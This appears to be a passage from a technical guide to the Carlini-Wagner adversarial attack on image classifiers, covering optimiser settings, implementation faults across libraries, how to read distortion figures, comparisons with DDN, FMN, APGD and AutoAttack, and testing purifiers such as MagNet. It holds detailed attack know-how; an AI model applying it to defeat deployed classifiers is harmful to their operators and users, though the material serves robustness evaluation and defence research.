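Running too few iterations is especially harmful on MNIST. Adam's steps in w are typically about as large as the learning rate. A black pixel starts at w = −7.6 and does not reach even 1% brightness until w = −2.3, which takes a few hundred steps at a rate of 0.01. A run of 100 iterations leaves the black background almost unchanged, so the attack can use only the pixels of the digit. The simplest test for too few iterations is to double the number and see whether the distortions fall.

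The learning rate can be too high as well as too low. Adam's first step moves nearly every entry of w by the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.01, this shifts a mid-grey pixel value by 0.005. Such shifts can add up to an L2 distance of 0.28 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while Carlini and Wagner's finished attack had a mean distance of only 0.17 for the easiest target. The first step can reach 2.6 over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, compared with a mean of 0.32 for their finished untargeted attack.

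The first step may cross the boundary even when c is far too small. The code then records a success, and the search keeps lowering c when it should be raising it. The best result comes from whichever iterations happened to produce a misclassified image as it drifted back towards the original. If all nine runs succeed on large images, this is a likely reason, and a lower learning rate with more iterations should reduce the distortion. Carlini (2016) writes in the code's instructions, *nn robust attacks*, that changing each setting in one direction strictly strengthens the attack, while changing it in the other speeds it up. However, lowering the learning rate strengthens the attack only if there are enough iterations.

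Early stopping saves time by ending runs that have stalled. Carlini's code checks the objective after every tenth of the iterations and can end the run if it has not fallen by at least 0.01% since the last check. Two details can make this rule end a run too soon:

- The check uses the sum over the whole batch. An image with a very large c can dominate the sum and end the run while the other images are still improving.
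- The first check, before any progress, compares the sum with 1,000,000. A batch of 100 images with c = 1,000 and margins of 14 starts at 1.4 million, so the run ends at once and every image counts as a failure.

Foolbox enables early stopping by default, and its documentation describes the option as stopping the attack once it finds an adversarial example. Code that did exactly this would return the first image across the boundary instead of the closest one. For a final result, it is best to turn early stopping off, or at least to check on a sample of images that it makes no difference.

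### Random restarts

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where more iterations won't help. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest running it several times from random points near the original input x. They draw each point uniformly from a ball around x whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so almost every starting point is about as far from x as that example, but in a random direction.

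Carlini's code starts every run from the original image, so a tester who wants restarts from other points has to add them. If a few restarts on a sample of images reduce the distances noticeably, the single-start figures were too high, and the whole test needs restarts. However, restarts multiply the computation, and if the total number of passes is fixed, each start gets fewer.

### The untargeted version

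Building an untargeted attack from targeted ones takes nine full attacks per CIFAR-10 image, one for each wrong class. The alternative is a single run with the untargeted margin loss, during which the leading wrong class can change. Carlini and Wagner describe the single run as more efficient but often less accurate.

In Carlini's code, one switch selects the targeted or untargeted attack, and the labels must match it. The targeted attack takes the classes to aim for, and the untargeted attack takes the original classes. If a tester supplies the original classes but leaves the switch on "targeted", which is the default, the attack aims for the class that the image already has. It succeeds at once and outputs the image almost unchanged. Supplying target classes to the untargeted attack has the same effect. In both cases, the success rate by the attack's own criterion is close to 100%, the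 mean distortion is close to 0, and the classifier is still right about nearly every image.

### Inputs and outputs in the wrong form

Carlini's code is written for pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. If a tester supplies pixels from 0 to 1, the code takes the arctanh of a number above 1 for every pixel brighter than mid-grey. The result is NaN (not a number), which spreads to the logits and the distance. Comparisons with NaN are always false, so the code never records a success and the model appears perfectly robust.

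Sometimes only the model receives the wrong range, for instance when it was trained on pixels from 0 to 1 and the attack gives it −0.5 to 0.5. The code still runs, but the model's input is much too dark, which causes mistakes unrelated to the attack. The tester can detect both errors by passing clean images through the attack's own conversion and checking that the accuracy matches the model's usual figure.

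The pixel scale also affects c. If an implementation measures distance on pixels from 0 to 255, the squared distance and the smallest working c are both 65,025 times larger, so the threshold in the linear example would rise from 0.08 to about 5,200. Perceptron's version avoids this by rescaling the squared distance to the pixel range, so its values of c are not comparable with those from Carlini's code on 0-to-255 inputs.

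The model must return logits. If it returns probabilities, the attack still runs, but it minimises the much weaker probability margin, f2. If the scores are all positive and add up to 1, the model is returning probabilities.

### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

The optimiser works with continuous values, but an image file normally stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The best change often ends right on the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error can undo its effect.

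In the linear example, the solution (0.62, 0.66) is (158.1, 168.3) on the 8-bit scale, which rounds to (158, 168). Rounding reduces the change to (0.1196, 0.1588) and a · δ from 1 to 0.994, so the attack fails. Raising the first pixel by one level, to 159, makes the attack succeed, with a · δ at 1.006 and a distortion of 0.2012. Raising the second pixel instead also works, but the distortion is 0.2020.

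Carlini and Wagner repair their examples in the same way, with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that the search never failed, and their success rates count only valid 8-bit images. Another option is to use a small positive κ. Rounding can reduce the margin by at most 0.0137 in the linear example, so κ = 0.014 would keep the example adversarial after rounding and add 1.4% to the distortion.

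Rounding is most likely to undo the attack on large images, because the change to each pixel is so small. If the mean untargeted distortion of 0.32 on Inception v3 were spread evenly over all the pixel values, each would change by about 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image exactly. Carlini's code outputs unrounded values, so the tester has to round them and repair any adversarial examples that stop working. The tester can check for these failures by saving the images, reloading them and rerunning the classifier.

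### How much libraries differ

Even with sensible settings, the result depends on which implementation a tester runs. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including five versions of the untargeted CW L2 attack. They limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which for CW had to include the search for c. They scored each version by its "optimality". To calculate it, they plotted robust accuracy against the distortion limit, took the area between that curve and the accuracy without an attack, and divided it by the same area for the best result that any attack found on each image. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a closer adversarial example for any image.

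The table gives results for five CIFAR-10 models. The first figure is the optimality in per cent. The second is the share of images misclassified with no limit on distortion, including those the model gets wrong without an attack.

| Model's defence | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 / 100 | 95.8 / 100 | 95.5 / 100 | 84.8 / 99.5 | 65.3 / 100 |
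| Certified defence | 58.2 / 88.1 | 58.3 / 99.6 | 44.0 / 76.3 | 46.6 / 71.5 | 60.3 / 73.1 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3 / 100 | 77.0 / 100 | 95.2 / 100 | 88.6 / 99.4 | 44.8 / 100 |
| Obfuscated gradients | 79.0 / 94.8 | 67.3 / 99.3 | 61.2 / 59.8 | 58.0 / 36.9 | 69.3 / 51.4 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 94.4 / 99.9 | 94.4 / 100 | 95.5 / 99.2 | 68.8 / 61.2 | 84.4 / 72.9 |

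On the undefended model, TorchAttacks' version succeeded on every image, but its adversarial examples were much further from the original images than AdvLib's, a problem that can't be seen from the success rate. TorchAttacks' version made 201 forward and 201 backward passes on average, about a fifth of the limit. ART's version made 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes. Cinà and colleagues note that some CW code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

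With no limit on distortion, ART's version left 39% of images correctly classified on the last model, while Foolbox's left none. An attacker with no limit can replace the image entirely, so the 39% reflects a weakness in ART's version rather than the model's robustness.

When an attack mostly fails, its success rate is more reliable than its optimality score. By the benchmark's definition, an attack that fools no additional images should score 0. But TorchAttacks' version of another attack, APGD, has a score of 66.2% even though it stopped after one forward pass on the undefended model and fooled no additional images.

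The benchmark also limits runs to 2,000 passes, a ninetieth of what Carlini's defaults allow, so wasted backward passes harm the results more than they would in a full run. However, it makes weak implementations look better than they are, because it keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run, whereas many implementations output only the last one. Someone who uses one of those implementations directly will get worse results than the benchmark reports.

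An attack's original code is not always the best implementation. On ImageNet with L2 distances, the APGD inventors' own code had an optimality of 36.2%, while AdvLib's version, which uses a different loss by default, reached 95.9%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. For CW, a tester can do this by running two libraries on the same undefended model and comparing the distances image by image. Large gaps point to a fault in one of them. If both pass, the tester can run both on the defended model and keep the smaller distance for each image.

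## Reading the distortion figures and choosing between attacks

For each image, a CW run returns either a failure or the closest adversarial example it found, with its L2 distortion. Most of the information about the model is in the distortions rather than the success rate. Because CW has no limit on distortion, its success rate should reach 100%, and a lower figure usually means a fault in the attack or its settings.

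### From distortions to robust accuracy

Suppose an untargeted run on ten images gives these distortions, in increasing order:

0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 4.1, failed

The 0 is again an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and the failure counts as infinite. Counting the distortions above each limit ε gives the robust accuracy:

| Limit ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
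| Images still classified correctly | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

One run gives the whole curve, and every figure on it is an upper bound. The 10% at ε = 5 comes entirely from the image on which the attack failed, so a tester should try to fix that failure before reporting the figure.

Papers often report only the mean distortion. The eight successful attacks on correctly classified images have a mean of 1.0, and a single distortion of 4.1 accounts for about half of that. If a weaker attack failed on that image but otherwise gave the same results, its mean over successes would be 0.56, and it would look stronger. This happened when Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool, an older attack, on an MNIST network. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images, and its mean over successes was 1.97, while its median with failures included was 2.29.

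The median of the ten distortions is 0.6, halfway between the fifth and sixth. It is the limit at which half the images are misclassified, and neither the distortion of 4.1 nor the failure affects it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) counts failures as infinite and misclassified clean images as 0, as the table above does. Rony and colleagues count a failure as the distance to a uniform grey picture. Cinà and colleagues point out that the median hides what happens at larger limits, where a faulty attack would be noticeable. It is better to print the curve, or at least the median with the success rate and the accuracy at a few limits.

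Three other choices can change the figures a lot:

- **Misclassified images.** Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images needed no change in the best case. Their best-case mean of 0.17 would be about 0.21 over the correctly classified images alone. On ImageNet they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly.
- **Target classes.** Robust accuracy in the usual sense needs the distance to the easiest wrong class, so figures for random or hardest targets make a model look more robust. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the 1,000 classes as targets, so the true easiest target may be easier than the one they found, and the true hardest harder.
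- **Image size.** If Carlini and Wagner had normalised by the number of pixel values, as Szegedy and colleagues did, their figures of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 and 0.32 for Inception v3 would be about 0.003 and 0.0006. By the plain distance, the Inception network looks about twice as robust as the CIFAR-10 one, and by the normalised distance it looks five times less robust.

### The 2016 results

The table gives the mean L2 distortions from Carlini and Wagner's paper. CW succeeded on every image in every row. "Distilled" networks use defensive distillation.

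| Network | DeepFool, any wrong class | CW, easiest target | CW, random target | CW, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | Failed | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | Failed | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet (Inception v3) | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The MNIST figures are much lower than the 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 in the same paper's comparison of objective functions. Carlini and Wagner don't explain the difference. Rony and colleagues later got 1.40 for an untargeted CW attack, 1.95 for the average target and 2.54 for the hardest, which supports the lower figures.

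DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest step to the boundary and takes it. In the two-pixel example, the margin starts at 1 and falls by 5 per unit of distance, so DeepFool would move 0.2 along (3, 4) and reach the best solution in one step. Real networks are nonlinear, so it repeats the step until the class changes, then stops without searching for a closer adversarial example.

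On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported a mean L2 distortion of 0.17 for CW and 0.85 for DeepFool. This result helped establish CW's reputation, but the gap between the two attacks varies a great deal. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues used Foolbox's version on a network of the same design and got 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for CW. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the means were 0.51 for DeepFool and 0.13 for CW.

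### How CW broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes the softmax by dividing the logits by a constant T, called the temperature:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 100, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 all give probabilities close to a third. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
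2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The recorded probabilities indicate which classes resemble each other. Learning from them was meant to reduce overfitting, and with it the blind spots that adversarial examples exploit.

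The defence instead stopped earlier attacks by making the gradient round to zero. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the second network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Setting T = 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. If the correct class's logit leads another's by 5 after division, it leads by 500 without it, and the other class has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. That is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, so both the probability and the gradient become zero.

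Zero gradients stopped DeepFool as well as L-BFGS. JSMA, which picks pixels to change in pairs, failed for the same reason when it used probabilities. It also failed with logits, because it gives every class equal weight. It may reject a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make this worse. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in one step, also began with zero gradients. Dividing the logits by T should have fixed that, but the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

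CW uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image tested against the distilled networks. For random targets, distillation raised the mean distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner say this adds almost no value, which somewhat understates the CIFAR-10 increase of about 80%. Still, a distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 of the 255 levels. Some of the increase may also come from CW landing further from the minimum distortion on the distilled network, since the distances it finds are only upper bounds on that minimum.

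Varying the temperature gives better evidence. In the original defensive distillation experiments on MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern when they reran JSMA. With CW, the correlation between temperature and mean distortion was −0.05. A higher temperature therefore made the older attacks fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

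Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. At κ = 40, all of them worked. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough.

### Faster minimum-distortion attacks

DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, is the attack that Rony and colleagues designed to avoid CW's slow search for c. It keeps a current radius and repeats three steps:

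1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to a set length and add it to δ.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current image is already misclassified, and otherwise enlarge it by 5%.
3. Rescale δ to the new radius and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The step length falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. Only the gradient's direction matters, so large changes in the size of the cross-entropy gradient are not a problem, but a gradient of exactly zero still is.

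Rony and colleagues timed untargeted versions of both attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. They ran CW with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each, with early stopping. The table gives the mean distortion and the total time on one graphics card.

| Dataset | CW | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 in 857 s | 1.456 in 1.5 s | 1.424 in 15 s |
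| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 in 1,793 s | 0.150 in 4.7 s | 0.148 in 48 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469 in 127,756 s | 0.383 in 594 s | 0.362 in 5,934 s |

On ImageNet, CW took over 35 hours and the short DDN run took about ten minutes, though the DDN run failed on 0.4% of images. Cutting CW to a single c and 100 iterations raised its mean L2 distortion there to 0.986. DDN's lead on ImageNet may be smaller than it looks. Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 on the same type of network, apparently by keeping the best of 100 targets, so Rony and colleagues' CW run was probably not the best possible. In targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the full CW attack did about as well as DDN or slightly better.

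FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), improves on DeepFool. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat near the current image. It finds the points on this flat boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. After crossing the boundary, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. It estimates distance as the logit gap divided by its slope, so multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change the result.

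FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues, works like DDN but uses the logit margin as its loss. It also estimates the first radius from the margin and its slope. In the two-pixel example this gives 1/5 = 0.2, which is correct. FMN handles L0, L1 and L∞ as well as L2. *HO-FMN* (2024) made it modular, so the tester can choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks at 1,000 forward passes per run, keeping the best of several settings for each image. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the median distortions were close: 0.67 for CW, 0.66 for FAB, 0.64 for DDN and 0.61 for FMN. With one setting for all images, the median rose to 0.86 for CW but only to 0.67 for FMN, so CW depends more than FMN on tuning.

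The differences were much larger on an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks, where CW's median was 4.22, DDN's 1.71, FAB's 1.36 and FMN's 1.23. More iterations help CW on this network, but not enough to match DDN. In Rony and colleagues' test of a network from the same source, the full CW attack reached a median of 2.11, compared with 1.90 for DDN.

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, show how misleading a short CW run can be. They measured the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' MNIST network at an L2 limit of 3 and compared it with that of their own network, whose outputs cannot change by more than its input does. This property guarantees a minimum distance to any adversarial example.

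| Maximum CW iterations | Madry and colleagues' network | Qian and Wegman's network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% |

Madry and colleagues' network seems far more robust at 1,000 iterations, but it is the weaker of the two from 10,000 on. Any ranking of defences from a single short run may therefore be wrong.

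### PGD and AutoAttack

PGD needs a separate run for each limit, but each run takes little compute, and most published robust accuracies are for one standard limit. Its weak points are its step size and its loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, so running it for many iterations does not make it a strong attack. They also found the distillation problem in a newer defence, where the gradient of the cross-entropy was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD barely worked until they divided the logits by a constant.

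Their version, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(Z_y − max{Z_i : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here y is the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5 but increases CW's margin from 2 to 200.

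Across 43 models with L∞ defences, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with CW's margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Most of the improvement therefore comes from replacing cross-entropy with a loss on logit differences. On individual models, CW's margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better. For L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune and combines four attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one or two cases, depending on the version. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a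 new defence, and it is the obvious choice for comparing a model with published results at a standard limit.

A minimum-distortion attack can be just as strong as a fixed-budget attack at a fixed distortion limit. Pintor and colleagues tested both types on an ImageNet model with an L2 limit of 0.15. FMN, a minimum-distortion attack, succeeded on 65.8% of images, and PGD, a fixed-budget attack, succeeded on 61.7%. Cinà and colleagues also turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-distortion ones by doubling or halving the limit ε and then running a binary search.

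### Where CW ranks now

Recent papers still recommend CW. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which tests attacks on tabular data, calls it state-of-the-art. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful than the fast gradient sign method and often a stronger benchmark for defences. However, the fast gradient sign method is easy to beat because it takes only one step.

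The results for the Carlini-Wagner attack are less favourable in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows optimality scores, where 100 is the best possible. The average covers all five CIFAR-10 models, and the other columns show three of them.

| Attack and implementation | Average | No defence | Certified defence | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 92.9 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 83.2 |
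| APGD, original code | 92.9 | 97.9 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 90.8 | 97.5 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| PGD, TorchAttacks | 83.0 | 93.9 | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| CW, AdvLib | 81.8 | 96.0 | 58.2 | 79.0 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 75.4 | 96.9 | 86.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 40.6 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 0.9 |

Taking each attack's best version, CW ranks eighth or ninth of the 15 L2 attacks, depending on where FAB is placed. TorchAttacks' version of FAB averages 83.1, and its average is that low only because it scores 50 on the model with obfuscated gradients, where it turned almost none of the classifier's correct predictions into errors.

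The benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes puts CW at a disadvantage. CW would do better with its full 90,000 iterations, and Rony and colleagues' results suggest that it would roughly match DDN on small ordinary networks. But few testers have the computing time to run that many iterations on a large model, and the full attack still did worse than DDN on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network. Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all the best attacks separate the step size from the size of the gradient, and that none of the top-ranked ones keeps a fixed step size, whereas CW uses a fixed learning rate.

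CW's result on obfuscated gradients is more encouraging, although it still scored well below APGD. FAB and DeepFool succeeded on more than 98% of images there, but their adversarial examples were very far from the originals. Both attacks estimate the boundary's position from a single gradient, so an unreliable gradient can make them move the image much too far. CW takes many small steps and can recover from a bad one.

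For a new L2 test, DDN or FMN is a better first choice than CW for measuring the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and APGD or AutoAttack is better for measuring accuracy at a single perturbation limit. CW is still worth running for comparison with older defence papers, because many of them report only CW results. It is also useful when the adversarial example must be misclassified by a clear margin, since κ sets that margin directly and DDN, FAB and FMN have no equivalent setting.

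CW's remaining use is as a second attack. Cinà and colleagues advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, because different attacks fail on different images. Rony and colleagues measured the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' MNIST network at an L2 limit of 1.5. It was 73.0% under CW and 69.9% under DDN. Using the smallest distance that CW, DDN or DeepFool found for each image lowered it to 67.3%.

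## Testing a purifier with an attack that ignores it

The most common test of a purifier leaves the purifier out of the attack. The tester runs CW on the bare classifier, passes each adversarial example x' through the purifier and checks whether C(P(x')) is the correct class. This simulates a purifier-blind attacker. The test takes little compute because the attack needs no gradient from the purifier and the same adversarial examples can be reused on any number of purifiers. *PurSAMERE*, a 2026 paper on a new purifier, still reports a version of this test that uses 20 steps of PGD instead of CW, and calls the attacker grey-box.

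### Why κ = 0 is an easy case

At κ = 0, CW's adversarial examples lie on the decision boundary, so a small change towards the original class restores the label. A purifier can make that change without removing most of the attacker's perturbation.

In the two-pixel example, both pixels start at 0.5 and the margin is 1 − a · δ with a = (3, 4). Suppose the second pixel is 0.5 in every natural image, so the purifier resets it to 0.5 and leaves the first pixel unchanged. This erases δ₂, and the margin after purification is 1 − 3δ₁.

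| κ | δ | Length | Margin before purification | Margin after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 | −1 | 0.28 |
| 16/9 | (0.333, 0.444) | 0.556 | −1.78 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.6 | −2 | −0.08 |

The blind attack fails at κ = 0 and κ = 1, but it succeeds once κ reaches 16/9. The purifier always removes 64% of the attack's progress towards the target, so the attack has to make more progress before purification.

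More generally, let m be the margin on the clean image and s the share of the attack's progress that survives purification. The attack reduces the margin by m + κ, of which s(m + κ) survives, so it succeeds when s(m + κ) ≥ m, or:

κ ≥ m(1 − s)/s

Here m = 1 and s = 0.36, which gives 16/9. With a clean margin of 14 and the same s, the attack would need a κ of about 25. This is one reason a test at κ = 0 or 1 can fail completely on a network with large logits. Real networks and purifiers are not linear, so the tester can't calculate the right κ beforehand and has to try a range.

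Trying a range of κ values also makes it possible to measure distance again. For each image, the tester keeps the smallest change that still causes a mistake after purification. The length of that change is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example for the whole defended system. In the example, the bound is 0.556, while CW's distortion of 0.2 at κ = 0 applies only to the classifier without the purifier.

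### How much a perfect projection could undo

The example assumes that a purifier can identify which part of a change is unnatural. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested how far this is true. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, shifted, rotated and distorted at random. Because they knew the generating process, they could search for the natural image closest to any adversarial example. The closest image was almost always the original. The attack had moved the image off the manifold of natural images nearly at right angles, so projecting it back onto the manifold undid the attack.

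This is better evidence for the idea of purification than for any actual purifier. Stutz and colleagues held the letter and font fixed during the search, so the projection could not land on the wrong letter, but a purifier doesn't know the correct class. They also stopped each attack as soon as the predicted class changed, so the result provides little evidence about adversarial examples with a high κ.

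They also found adversarial examples on the manifold by adjusting the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. In one example, the tail of a handwritten 8 was removed. These examples were much harder to find and usually needed larger changes to the image, but even a perfect projection onto the manifold would leave them unchanged.

### MagNet's reformer and detectors

MagNet combines a purifier, which Meng and Chen call the reformer, with one or more detectors that can reject an input. The reformer is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an internal code. Meng and Chen trained it on clean images only, so it should reproduce natural images accurately and make unnatural ones more natural.

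One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error, ‖x − P(x)‖, and rejects the input if the error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen chose each threshold using clean images. On MNIST they used two such detectors, one with the L1 distance and one with L2, and allowed each to reject at most 0.1% of clean images.

The other kind compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the reformer, p = F(x) and q = F(P(x)). It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where r is the average of p and q:

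JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/rᵢ)

This is zero when p and q agree and grows as they differ more. With ordinary probabilities it is often close to zero even when the logits differ, because the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the same class in both. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax. On CIFAR-10 they used two detectors of this kind, with temperatures of 10 and 40, and one detector based on reconstruction error.

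They ran Carlini's code for the untargeted attack on the bare classifier, with these results:

| Dataset | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, MagNet | Blind CW, no defence | Blind CW, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

On CIFAR-10, MagNet seems to do better on attacked images than on clean ones because rejecting an adversarial image counts as correct, while rejecting a clean one counts as a mistake. A detector that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. Accuracy under attack, when scored this way, is only meaningful alongside accuracy on clean images.

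Unlike many later testers, Meng and Chen also varied κ. Accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST for every κ they tried from 0 to 40, and above 80% on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped in the middle of the range. The reformer repaired most images at low κ and the detectors rejected them at high κ, but neither worked as well in between.

Adding a detector to the two-pixel example produces the same gap. The purifier moves the second pixel by 0.16(1 + κ), which is also the reconstruction error. If the detector rejects errors above 0.48, it catches every blind attack with κ above 2. The purifier defeats every blind attack with κ below 1.78, so the attack succeeds only between 1.78 and 2, a range that a tester who tried only 0, 5 and 10 would miss.

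With a stricter threshold of 0.4, the detector catches everything above κ = 1.5, leaving no κ at which a blind CW attack works. Yet raising only the first pixel by a third would fool the classifier after purification and produce no reconstruction error. Raising κ moves the blind attack further in the same direction, which is the wrong one in this example. On a real network the direction can change with κ, but nothing in the attack's objective favours changes that the purifier leaves intact.

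Meng and Chen admitted that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak. This turned out to be right, even for attackers who knew nothing of MagNet.

### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to CW's objective:

minimise c · f(x') + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x' ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is CW's margin loss, ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and setting β to 0 gives CW. The squared L2 term favours many small changes. The L1 term adds β per unit of change, however small the change is, so the attack tends to leave unimportant pixels alone and change the useful ones more. Statisticians call this combination of penalties the elastic net.

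CW's tanh substitution does not suit the new term. When Chen and colleagues tried it, raising β hardly affected the results. They work on the pixels directly instead, and each iteration has two parts:

1. Take a gradient step on CW's own objective, without the L1 term.
2. Look at each pixel's total change from the original. If it is at most β, restore the original value. Otherwise shrink the change by β and clip the pixel to the valid range.

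With β = 0.01, a change of 0.004 becomes 0 and a change of 0.3 becomes 0.29. (The textbook version of this step shrinks by β times the step size. As printed, the algorithm shrinks by β itself, so with a step size of 0.01 a β of 0.1 acts like a weight of 10 in the objective. A tester who codes the attack from the formula should not expect the paper's values of β to carry over.)

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the elastic-net attack reduced the mean L1 distortion from CW's 13.6 to 6.1 but raised the mean L2 distortion from 0.39 to 0.61. Its examples also transferred better when Chen and colleagues made them on an ordinary MNIST network and tested them on a defensively distilled one. The elastic-net attack reached a success rate of nearly 99% at κ = 50, while CW peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40.

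In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu and colleagues, including one of the attack's inventors, tested the attack on MagNet without adapting it to the defence. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and raised κ in steps of 5, up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if the detectors accepted the image and the classifier misclassified it after it passed through the reformer. The table gives the highest success rate at any κ and the mean L2 distortion of the successful examples.

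| Dataset | Blind CW | Blind elastic-net attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% (distortion 1.48) | 90.2% (distortion 2.80) |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% (distortion 0.13) | 79.8% (distortion 0.81) |

The elastic-net attack used much larger L2 changes, so this is not a comparison at equal distortion. But CW was free to make larger changes too, by raising κ, and that did not help it. On CIFAR-10, a small β of 0.001 already raised the success rate to 69.2% at a distortion of 0.24. (The paper's L1 distortions are no use here. Several are smaller than the L2 distortion of the same examples, which is impossible.)

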